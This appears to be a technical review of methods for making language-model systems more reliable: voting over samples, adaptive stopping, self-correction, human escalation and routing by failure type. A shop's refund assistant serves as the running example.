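Suppose a missing notice makes the refund assistant more likely to be wrong than right on one request in ten, and the other requests are easy. Even a majority vote over a million sampled answers would leave a 10% error rate.

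Polling different models doesn't necessarily remove the shared causes of error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of 15 models on legal questions, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from giving weaker models' votes the same weight as the best model's.

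Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, taking eight samples per problem. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched was 30% without reasoning and 49% with it. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons. It also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong or unusable by a factor of 2.7 on average, so voting decided the answer to fewer problems. The two effects roughly cancelled.

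Agreement among samples is therefore evidence, but not proof, that an answer is correct. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed, although the model versions in that study were not recorded. Jourlin found that on 181 especially hard questions, GPT-OSS was right 21% of the time when at least four of five samples agreed and 31% of the time when two or three did. On the full set of 500 questions, high agreement was still a useful reason to accept Phi-4's answers, so its value depends on the mix of questions.

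Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat an ordinary majority vote in any of the 280 combinations. The weights almost never changed the winner. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proposes the more modest step of changing how many votes a decision needs when a wrong acceptance does more harm than a wrong rejection. The threshold accounts for correlated errors but can't remove them.

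### How many samples are enough?

A fixed number of samples wastes computation on questions where the first few agree. One common stopping rule, described in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), uses only the counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the two most frequent answers. It treats the leader's true share of the votes between them, $\theta$, as unknown, with every value equally likely at first. After the votes,

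$$\theta\sim\text{Beta}(v_1+1,\;v_2+1),$$

and the system stops when $P(\theta>0.5)$ exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%. After three identical answers, this probability is 93.75%, so the system draws a fourth. If that agrees too, the probability is 96.9% and it stops. If the count is instead four to one after five samples, the probability is only 89% and sampling continues.

Without the Christmas notice, the refund assistant would probably give the same refusal four times and stop. The 96.9% is the probability that the refusal would remain the majority answer after unlimited sampling, not the probability that it is right. *PETS* (2026) explicitly aims for this agreement, allocating samples so that a small vote matches the result of an infinitely large one. Such methods reduce the number of samples a vote needs, but they still return the wrong answer when the majority is wrong.

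Other rules use more information. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses the model's confidence in each response. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* can stop early when a solution in words and a solution in code reach the same answer. The two formats may fail in different ways, so their agreement is more informative than agreement between two similar attempts, though both could still be wrong if they lack the same fact.

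For a batch of questions with a fixed sampling budget, *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* suggests drawing two samples per question, then using the rest on questions whose answers disagree. With 16 samples and four questions, the first round uses eight and leaves eight for the uncertain questions, whereas an equal split gives each question four. This works best if the right answer has a clear lead that a few more samples can reveal. According to theory reviewed in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of samples a vote needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the leading answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. With a verifier that can check the answers, halving the gap only doubles that number.

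If a question lacks necessary information, the system should stop altogether. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects such questions by measuring the density of phrases such as "without the details" in the model's reasoning. The method records the highest density in each of $n$ reasoning traces on answerable questions. It sets the threshold at the value ranked $\lceil0.95(n+1)\rceil$ from the bottom, which is the 95th of 99, to halt no more than 5% of answerable questions by mistake. The system checks every 250 tokens and stops if the density exceeds the threshold. This needs no examples of flawed questions, but the 5% guarantee can fail if the questions differ from those used to set the threshold.

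### Can a model correct itself without new information?

A model can also review and revise its previous answer instead of starting again. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) calls this intrinsic self-correction if the same model writes, criticises and revises the answer without tools, reference answers or human feedback. The paper notes that such revision can make a model abandon a correct answer. An improvement after a search or a failed program test is not evidence that the model could have found the mistake by itself.

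Intrinsic correction worked well for gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics, but telling a small model to recheck planted arithmetic errors changed nothing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Li suggesting that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do, because their remaining errors are deeper. A good model can therefore have a low correction rate, but a low rate makes rechecking less useful.

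Pagadala and colleagues also studied what happens when a model's earlier wrong answer stays in the conversation, using four models and 709 questions. When the models committed to an answer without new evidence, they repeated the mistake 84% of the time if the earlier reply had been hedged and 95% of the time if it had been confident. Accuracy was 83–87 points higher when the models were given passages that contained the answer than when they were given passages on the same topic that lacked it. With the passages that contained the answer, three of the four models did almost as well when the old answer stayed in the conversation as when it was removed.

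Nemotron was the exception. With the same answer-bearing passages, it was right 73% of the time if the conversation didn't include its earlier answer, 57% if it had stated that answer confidently, and 40% if a user insisted on it. gpt-oss-120b also fell from 95% to 82% when the user insisted, but it abstained more often than it repeated the mistake. If the refund assistant finds the missing notice, the shop should therefore test a retry with the notice and without the old refusal.

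## When does passing a case to a person help?

A supervisor at the shop has the authority to waive a return deadline, and even the strongest model does not. The supervisor may also know things the model doesn't, such as that the shop extended the deadline for Christmas. A supervisor is also accountable, so the customer has someone to complain to and someone has to explain the decision.

Who should make a decision and answer for it depends on the kind of decision, not on how likely the reply is to be wrong. Even if a shop's assistant could predict almost perfectly which deadlines a supervisor would waive, the shop might still want the supervisor to decide. It should send such cases to the supervisor by a fixed rule, such as one covering every request for an exception, and use a failure forecast only for the rest. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight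 depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers and partly on the reviewers' competence. A supervisor who sees only low-confidence replies can't catch the confident mistakes. The paper recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

For the remaining cases, human review is another intervention that can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 90% of the wrong answers they review but spoils 5% of the right ones.

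| Cases sent to review | Errors among them | Rescues | Harms | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 300 at random | 60 | 54 | 12 | 842 |
| 300 flagged by a forecast | 150 | 135 | 7.5 | 927.5 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 40 | 940 |

Selecting cases by the forecast raises accuracy to about 92.8%, compared with 84.2% when the same number are selected at random. Reviewing the other 700 cases too would add only 12.5 right answers. Let $e$ be the share of reviewed cases that are errors, $r$ the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and $h$ the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. Review corrects more answers than it spoils only if $er>(1-e)h$, or equivalently $e>h/(r+h)$. This threshold is 5.3% here, and 16.7% for a hastier reviewer who corrects half the errors and spoils a tenth of the right answers.

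Reviewers also have limited time. If the shop pays for ten hours of review, 300 cases get two minutes each. Suppose a cautious operator sends 600 cases instead, with 185 errors among them, and the correction rate falls from 90% to 60% because each case gets only one minute. The total then falls from 927.5 right answers to about 890, even though more of the errors reached the reviewer. If the reviewer gets 300 cases but approves half of them unread, the gain from review is halved and the total is about 864.

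### Do people do better on the cases a model finds hard?

Sending low-confidence cases to a person, like sending them to a stronger model, helps only if the recipient does better on them than the original model. Two experiments, each with several hundred people, reached different results.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested passing cases to people in fact-checking. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict as its answer and the level of agreement as its confidence. They also had 475 paid participants, who were not specialist fact-checkers, rate the same sentences without seeing the AI's verdicts. The combined system used the participants' majority vote for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

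Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 participants with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. The table shows accuracy in both experiments.

| | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Mixed tasks (Xu and colleagues) |
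|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Routed by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on its low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on the same cases | 71.3% | 28.4% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall in both experiments. In fact-checking, they were more accurate than the AI where it was unsure, so passing those cases to them helped. On the mixed tasks, the questions that GPT-5-mini was least sure about were even harder for the participants. Bouchard found the same problem of shared difficulty in cascades of models, where a stronger model takes the place of the person.

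On the mixed tasks, people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so an oracle choosing the better answer each time would have reached about 78% accuracy. But GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which questions those were.

The type of task probably explains part of the difference. Most people can check a sentence against a web page, but few can answer graduate-level science questions, on which the participants scored 44% and GPT-5-mini 68%. Specialists would presumably have done better, so the result is more a reason to choose reviewers carefully than a reason to avoid human review. The fact-checking gain may also be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues picked one of the best thresholds using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. However, routing was more accurate than the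 AI alone over a range of thresholds, so the choice of threshold can't explain the whole gain.

The gain took roughly 60 hours of human work. Participants completed about 25 ratings an hour, and each of the 280 sentences received 5.5 ratings on average. With these ratings, the system got about 30 more sentences right, or one for every two hours of work. A single rating per sentence would take only 11 hours, but individual raters were less accurate than the majority vote (75.1% against 80.6% over the whole set), so some of the improvement would probably disappear.

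### What should the reviewer see?

Participants in the basic version of these experiments gave their own answers without seeing the AI's. In a workplace, the reviewer usually starts from the system's proposed answer. This saves time but can lead to over-reliance, where the reviewer accepts the answer even when it is wrong.

Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance, which differed in whether they showed search results, selected quotations, the AI's explanation, its verdict and its confidence. Showing the explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely too much on the AI. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and the combined system's accuracy reached 91.3%.

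As the raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that suggested an answer made them worse. An operator who tests a review screen on new staff should therefore test it again a few months later. Operators can also have reviewers commit to a decision before they see the system's, which Jain and colleagues report has reduced over-reliance in earlier work, though this loses some of the time the proposal would have saved.

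Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model scored 37.7% by itself, less than one question lower on the 122 test questions. Participants improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller improvement was not statistically significant.

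Splitting each question into parts and giving people the parts on which the model was unsure raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three of the benchmarks, though each had only a few test questions. It didn't help with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned the topic of the conversation, not whether a speaker was being deceptive.

In a further user study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or a model-written explanation. Both the passages and the explanations made checking more efficient than the full document did, and users remained highly confident. But the explanations made users rely more on the answers and detect fewer of the wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may be better for complex ones. For the refund assistant,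 this suggests showing the supervisor the order and the return policy before the proposed refusal.

The participants in these experiments saw explanations of the AI's answer. Explaining why the system escalated the case might have a different effect. A supervisor who reads that two orders match the request knows what to check without being pushed toward an outcome. But they might focus on which headphones the customer means and miss that the assistant counted the days from the wrong date. The shop could test this by showing supervisors the reason in a random half of escalated cases and comparing how many errors they catch with and without it.

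### How much review does an agent need?

An operator may want to know how few cases people have to review for the whole system to be reliable enough. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI developed a procedure for this and tested it on 16 agents and 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate" (too little data or a medically ambiguous case), and states its confidence. The system accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician.

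If the system accepts a share $c$ of the verdicts, a share $a$ of those are right, and clinicians are right on a share $a_h$ of the cases they review, the reliability of the whole system is

$$R=ca+(1-c)a_h.$$

The procedure has three steps.

1. On 375 of the cases, the operator finds the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the estimate of $R$ at least five percentage points above the target.
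2. The operator fixes this threshold and applies it to the other 375 cases.
3. The operator replaces $a$ with its 95% lower confidence bound on those cases. The agent qualifies if $R$ still reaches the target.

With a target of 76%, for example, the system accepted 264 of Claude Sonnet 5's 375 verdicts, of which about 221 (83.7%) were right. The lower bound on that share is about 79.5%. With clinicians assumed to be right 90% of the time, the pessimistic estimate of reliability is

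$$0.704\times0.795+0.296\times0.9\approx0.826,$$

so Sonnet 5 qualified with 29.6% of its cases under review. The next table compares it with GPT-5.4, which was almost equally accurate without review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases reviewed to qualify at 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| The same, if clinicians are right 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |
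| The same as the third row, but always reviewing "indeterminate" verdicts | 31.2% | 21.1% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Both amounts of review seem large for a target only about three points above what the agents achieved alone. The safety margin explains most of this, since the two systems' estimated reliability was well above the target, at 82.8% and 85.6%. The margin seems worth having, because across all the targets tested, 95% of the policies chosen with it qualified on the held-out cases, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

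Comparing agents at a single reliability target can still mislead, because some agents use only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and it met the target only when every case was reviewed. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold made the system much more reliable than the target required.

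The largest uncertainty is the clinicians' accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues assumed this accuracy rather than measuring it, and assumed it stays the same however hard the selected cases are. When they lowered the assumed accuracy from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases reviewed across all agents and targets rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a clinician. Experienced clinicians may well reach 90%, but review doesn't reliably help in general. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

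It also reports that reviewers must be at least 67.7% accurate for the policy chosen for Sonnet 5 to qualify, and at least 80.5% accurate for the one chosen for GPT-5.4. A hospital can check its staff against these figures by mixing cases with known answers into the queue.

The main policy uses the same threshold for all four verdicts. Chatrath and colleagues argue that separate rules for each verdict would add nothing, because confidence helps to identify errors within every verdict type. But the verdict type could still help to identify errors among cases with the same confidence. Agents were about 89% confident on average in both their "yes" and their "no" verdicts, yet 86% of the "yes" verdicts were right, compared with only 66% of the "no" verdicts.

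The paper's own comparison also favored a policy that always reviewed "indeterminate" verdicts and applied a threshold to the rest. This policy needed 48.9% review on average, compared with 53.0% for the single threshold. In a comparison that removed the effect of coarse confidence values, it still needed less review on average to reach 80% reliability, but it needed more for 10 of the 16 agents. The paper concedes that using both kinds of information would be better than using either alone.

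All these figures count a verdict as a success if it matches the reference answer. About 22% of the runs, including some with correct verdicts, had a defect in the investigation serious enough to disqualify them. Counting those runs as failures raised average review from 53.0% to 69.8%. An operator who has to justify how a decision was made, as well as the decision itself, should therefore plan for considerably more review.

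### Does learning when to escalate save money?

A classifier that combines several signals may choose cases for review better than a single confidence score. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a rule. The test used 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Nine models made the decisions.

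Their classifier learned from labelled examples to predict whether the model's decision was right. Its inputs were the model's token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and whether the model had called the case inconclusive. They compared the classifier with three scores based on token probabilities alone and with trusting every decision. On the texts, the classifier raised the AUROC for predicting GPT-4o-mini's errors from 0.84 to 0.93 and more than halved the number of reviews.

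They report that this cut the cost for GPT-4o-mini by 71%, from $132 with the best single score to $38. However, their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it subtracts the avoided loss from a total that already excludes it. The reported F1 scores are enough to work out how many errors each policy caught and count each cost once. In the study, a review costs about 64% as much as a missed error.

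| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost, with a missed error as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Best single score | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 |
| Learned classifier | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

On this count, using the classifier costs 43% less than using the best single score, but only 7% less than having no review. At this price, a review is worthwhile only if the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 71% of the decisions the classifier escalated were wrong, just above that threshold, compared with 35% for the single score.

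The calculation also assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer corrected 90% of the errors and introduced no new ones, the classifier's cost would rise to about 150 and the saving would disappear. Review would be much more worthwhile in a hospital, where missing an error can be far worse than using a few minutes of a clinician's time.

On videos, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each of these test sets contained only 45 errors, so neither change is measured very precisely.

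The moderation model could also give a reason for not deciding, either that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy didn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to update the guidelines. This seems sensible, because reviewing posts one at a time doesn't fix a gap in the policy. Removing the indicators for these reasons from the classifier raised costs, most visibly for two of the Gemini models. But the study did not test whether reviewers made better decisions when they knew the reason.

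### Should ignorance and doubt lead to different people or models?

A system can also use the apparent cause of a failure to decide whether a stronger model or a person should take the case. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade for technical questions about telecommunications. A model with 1.5 billion parameters tries first, on hardware close to the user. If it can't answer, the question can go to a 7-billion-parameter model in the cloud or to a human expert.

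The cascade applies two tests to each model. A model fails the knowledge test if its confidence varies too much across slightly different versions of the model or the prompt, which the system takes to mean that the model doesn't know the subject. It fails the confidence test if its average confidence across those versions is too low. If the small model fails the knowledge test, the question goes to the cloud model. If it passes the knowledge test but fails the confidence test, the question goes straight to the expert, on the theory that the question may be ambiguous and a larger model would not resolve the ambiguity. If the cloud model fails either test, the question also goes to the expert.

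Hou and colleagues used 100 graded questions to choose thresholds that would keep disagreement with the expert at or below 30%, with a statistical guarantee of the kind used for abstention. The cascade met this limit and cost less than sending everything to the expert. With thresholds chosen without the statistical correction, disagreement exceeded 30%.

The saving depends on the expert being very cheap. The experiment priced an expert's answer at 10 units and the cloud model's at 7, whereas a specialist's time normally costs many times more than a call to a small model. The 30% error limit was also close to the cloud model's error rate, and with stricter limits most questions went to the expert. At realistic prices, a cascade that sends most of its questions to a specialist would cost almost as much as sending every question to the specialist.

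The expert in the experiment was the benchmark's answer key, so it was never wrong. If a real expert answered 60% of the questions and got 10% of those wrong, that would add six percentage points of error the guarantee doesn't cover. The main comparisons also don't include a cascade with only one of the two tests, so they don't show whether separating ignorance from doubt improved the routing. Even if it did, an ambiguous request should usually go back to the user, because an expert can't tell what the user meant either.

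## Does choosing by failure type beat one fixed policy?

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, a large study from December 2026, compares routing by failure type with policies that ignore the type, which Hou and colleagues' telecom experiment did not do. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Amazon gave the same 1,872 test tasks to four models: the small open model Qwen3.5-9B and the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from nine benchmarks covering factual questions, reading comprehension, web-style search, mathematics, programming, spreadsheets and formal procedures. The researchers then varied three other parts of the system.

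- A skill is a set of written instructions added to the prompt. The tests used no skill, a skill that Qwen wrote in one call, or skills produced by two methods that learn from earlier attempts.
- The harness is the software around the model. The minimal level uses the benchmark's own prompt. The next levels add a standard answer format or tool interface, then error messages with up to three retries, and finally one revision in which the model isn't told whether its answer was right.
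- The budget caps tokens, turns and time at a low, medium or high level.

The abstract reports about 0.72 million trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt, but the main text reports nearly 0.9 million. Every setup was run on the same tasks, so the researchers could change one part at a time and see which results improved or got worse.

The value of an intervention depended heavily on the rest of the system. When asked which company won a free Super Bowl advertisement, Qwen replied in a full sentence, which the benchmark marked wrong because it accepted only the name. An 18-word skill telling the model to give the shortest possible answer added 66.2 points on that benchmark with the minimal harness. With the error-feedback harness, it added only 2.2 points, because that harness already enforced short answers. A router that learned the skill's value with the minimal harness would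 badly overestimate it with the error-feedback harness.

The researchers assigned each failure one of eight causes, based on the earliest decisive error in the trajectory. They finalized each label before checking whether any intervention had repaired the failure. Most labels came from logged errors, the benchmark's records or simple rules. For example, a wrong answer to a factual question in SimpleQA counted as missing knowledge.

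The labels cover only 2,225 of 3,939 failures (56.5%), and the unlabelled failures were harder to repair. Error feedback rescued 5.4% of them and 16.8% of the labelled ones. The researchers also dropped the 305 mathematics labels from the analysis of failure types, because a second model's labels agreed with them barely more often than chance. When an author checked 200 of the remaining labels, 119 of 120 were confirmed on SimpleQA but only 37 of 80 on the other benchmarks. The labels were more reliable for identifying the kind of intervention. The original and checked labels implied the same kind in 51 of the 63 non-SimpleQA cases that the check could settle. The check was fairly weak, since a language model proposed the labels used for it and the author accepted all 200.

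### Do different failures respond to different interventions?

Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers matched each type of failure with an intervention. They paired procedural failures, such as skipping a required step, with a skill. They paired execution failures, which here include tool errors and badly formatted answers, with error feedback, and capability failures, such as missing knowledge, with a stronger model. The table shows how often each intervention succeeded on 748 of Qwen's failures.

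| Failure type | Failures | Skill | Error feedback | High budget | Stronger model | Match minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 53 | 20.75% | 9.43% | 3.77% | 37.74% | +3.77 points |
| Execution | 428 | 18.41% | 33.50% | 5.17% | 48.18% | +9.58 points |
| Capability | 267 | 1.50% | 0.37% | 1.12% | 65.54% | +64.54 points |

Matching the intervention to the failure type was clearly better than the average alternative for execution and capability failures. For procedural failures, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.66 to 14.47 points, which includes zero, so there is no reliable match.

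However, the stronger model repaired the most failures in every row, so choosing by type couldn't repair more of these failures than always calling the stronger model, though it could save money. Choosing by type is more useful to an operator who has to keep the small model, since feedback repaired 15.09 points more of the execution failures than a skill, the next best option.

The gain of 64.54 points mainly shows that GPT-5.6 Sol knows many facts that Qwen doesn't, because all 267 capability failures came from SimpleQA. In several benchmarks, nearly all labelled failures were of one type, so knowing the type was almost the same as knowing the benchmark. For example, 587 of the 588 labelled spreadsheet failures were execution failures. On the two benchmarks with a useful mix of types, the label slightly improved predictions of which interventions would help. It raised AUPRC by 7.0 points,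 but the gain in AUROC was too small to distinguish from zero.

The table also leaves out harms, because it covers only tasks that had already failed. Across all four models, adding error feedback rescued 3,886 wrong results and harmed 2,340 right ones.

When the researchers compared one intervention of each kind on the same failure, none succeeded in 59.7% of the comparisons, so even a perfect router would have left those tasks unsolved. A combination of interventions, or one the researchers didn't try, might have solved some of them.

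Search is an example of an intervention outside the main comparison. The researchers tested it separately, running Qwen once on 300 SimpleQA questions.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.0% | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Instruction to request missing facts, but no search | 2.0% | 15.0% | 83.0% |
| The same instruction, with search on request | 60.0% | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| Search for every question | 72.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |

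The instruction alone led the model to abstain instead of making most of its wrong guesses, but it didn't produce more right answers. Search then supplied the facts. Matching the intervention to the failure clearly worked, but the fixed policy of searching for every question gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, presumably in part because the model didn't always ask when it needed to. The search drew on pages that the benchmark cites as sources, so an ordinary web search would probably help less.

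### Why did routing each request do worse?

The researchers built two routers that chose among setups of Qwen before it attempted a task. One predicted the best setup directly from the task's text. The other predicted the failure type from the text and then applied the setup for that type. Each fixed policy used the same skill and harness for every task.

| Policy | Performance | Tokens per task |
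|---|---|---|
| Fixed skill without error feedback | 38.99% | 2,854 |
| Fixed skill with error feedback | 45.29% | 4,070 |
| Router using the task's text | 39.42% | 3,621 |
| Router using the predicted failure type | 40.10% | 4,264 |
| Oracle tested on separate runs | 49.24% | 2,359 |

Predicting the failure type added 0.68 points, which could easily be chance, and the router still scored more than five points below the better fixed policy. The oracle chose the best action from one run and was scored on two others. An oracle scored on the same runs it chose from reached 58.12%, but about nine points of that came from picking lucky runs. Routing could therefore realistically add about four points here.

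This was a hard test for the routers because they had no training data from the family of benchmarks used to test them. A shop would train a router on its own past requests. Even that might not be enough, since routers that Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained and tested on the same benchmarks still solved 18.5 to 28.9 percentage points fewer problems than an oracle.

A router has more information if it waits until after a first attempt. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which of Qwen's failures error feedback would repair, and it reached an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.796 when predicting from the benchmark alone. They then used the recorded runs to calculate what different policies would have achieved.

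| Policy | Accuracy | Harms per 100 tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use feedback | 33.71% | 0 | 3,190 |
| Always use feedback | 41.60% | 2.20 | 3,729 |
| Restart the 20% of failures that look most repairable | 40.02% | 0.74 | 4,389 |
| Restart every failure with feedback | 42.13% | 0.87 | 6,267 |
| Oracle | 43.12% | 0.13 | 4,241 |

The classifier gained little because always using feedback already repairs the failures that feedback can repair. Predicting those failures helps only if it avoids harm or saves computation. Feedback harmed 2.2 tasks in 100, so a router could gain at most 2.2 points by withholding it, and the oracle gained 1.5. Always using feedback took only 17% more tokens than never using it, so there was little computation to save. A router that first tries a task without feedback spends tokens on both that attempt and the restart. Restarting every failure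 was half a point more accurate than always using feedback but took 68% more tokens.

Even these results are too favourable to routing. The policies that restarted failures relied on knowing which first attempts had failed, information a deployed system wouldn't have. The classifier also had access to several earlier attempts at the same task, so the AUROC for a single attempt would probably be lower. In another test, a router used the first attempt to choose between keeping the result and restarting with feedback. It scored 49.25% and used 13,677 tokens per task, while always using feedback scored 51.01% and used 10,243.

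### What if the failure leaves no sign?

Feedback can repair an error only if something reveals it. In one of the procedure benchmarks, an agent made a payment although a required condition wasn't met. The payment tool raised no error, so the harness had nothing to report. The refund assistant's mistaken refusal doesn't raise an error either.

The researchers sorted Qwen's failures by whether the trajectory contained an error signal and checked which ones feedback repaired. On SQuAD, the reading comprehension benchmark, feedback repaired 76.9% of the failures with a signal and 1.3% of those without. Almost all of these repairs corrected the format of the answer. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the figures were 24.2% and 1.5%.

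An error signal isn't always enough to get a correct result, though. In the programming tasks, Qwen saw an error in 70–76% of runs but repaired at most 2% of those, because the test results didn't show what to change. In the spreadsheet tasks, it fixed about two-thirds of the errors it responded to, yet only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook.

The researchers also tried calling a stronger model only when Qwen's final trajectory contained a visible problem, such as a tool error, a refusal or an answer that was too long. Of the results this rule flagged, 98–100% were wrong, but it caught only 11% of Qwen's failures because the other 89% showed no visible problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the average score over five benchmarks was as follows.

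| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always use Qwen | 47.5 |
| Escalate the same number of tasks at random | 48.3 |
| Escalate when there is a visible problem | 48.6 |
| Always use GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0 |
| Escalate exactly Qwen's failures (oracle) | 70.4 |

The stronger models also repaired a smaller share of the visible failures (22–23%) than of the silent ones (32–45%). A router that waits for a visible error will therefore miss most of the failures that a stronger model could repair.

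The 89% describes the failures that remained after Qwen had received error messages and retried, so many of the visible ones had already been repaired. It also applies only to this rule, which didn't use token probabilities, stated confidence or disagreement among samples. Those signals might reveal some of the silent failures. Detecting them would be very valuable, since the oracle in the table scored 10.4 points more than always using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that required knowing only which answers were wrong, not why.

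An operator can also add checks that detect silent errors. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used a program to recompute the agent's reported total from its tool results and confirm that the agent had made every required call. Together, the two checks caught 96% of the failures, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs. Resuming flagged runs from the last step that gathered facts repaired 45% of them, compared with 16% for plain resampling. Task success rose from 52% to 73%.

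The most effective repair message named the failed check but gave none of the correct values, so the agent needed only a little information about the type of error. These checks work when a program can recompute the result from records. For the refund assistant, a program could count the days since delivery but couldn't supply the missing Christmas notice.

### Is it enough to choose once for each kind of work?

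The researchers had more success with a much coarser choice, picking one model for each benchmark. They ran Qwen and a stronger model on 20 tasks with known answers per benchmark. If the stronger model scored higher, they used it for the whole benchmark, and otherwise they used Qwen. The table shows average scores, with the cost per 1,000 tasks in brackets. Each average covers 20 combinations of benchmark and skill.

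| Stronger model | Always use the stronger model | Choose after a 20-task pilot | Oracle choice for each combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6 ($9.44) | 50.4 ($5.50) | 51.1 ($4.47) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.9 ($9.29) | 50.8 ($5.71) | 51.7 ($4.70) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.5 ($8.32) | 57.4 ($5.31) | 58.1 ($4.89) |

Always using Qwen scored 42.3. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the pilot therefore beat both fixed policies and cost 36% less than always using the stronger model. These costs include running the pilot but not labelling its tasks. Qwen is counted as free because it ran on the researchers' own computers.

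Nearly half of the 3.9-point gain came from avoiding a single combination. On questions with the relevant passages supplied, a skill optimised for Qwen led GPT-5.6 Sol to fill the answer field with a worksheet. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 12.2, compared with 47.9 for Qwen. Avoiding this combination raised the average across all 20 by about 1.8 points.

Much of the rest probably also came from answer formats. On SQuAD without a skill, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3 with the fullest harness and Qwen scored 79.3, but about 95% of responses across the four models contained the right answer. An operator who fixed the format could have got part of the gain without a pilot. A pilot is still useful because it can show that a setup works badly before anyone knows why.

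When the choice was between harnesses with and without error feedback, the pilot raised the average score only from 48.6 to 48.8, because feedback was almost never much worse than going without it. A pilot is worth running when each option is better in some cases.

A pilot of 20 tasks can detect only large differences. Suppose a stronger model would rescue 25% of the shop's refund answers and harm 15%, a net gain of ten percentage points. The weaker model would still come out ahead in about 19% of 20-request pilots and tie in about 11%. With 50 requests, these figures fall to about 11% and 5%. In the study, a 50-task pilot came within 0.4 points of the oracle, but at a higher cost.

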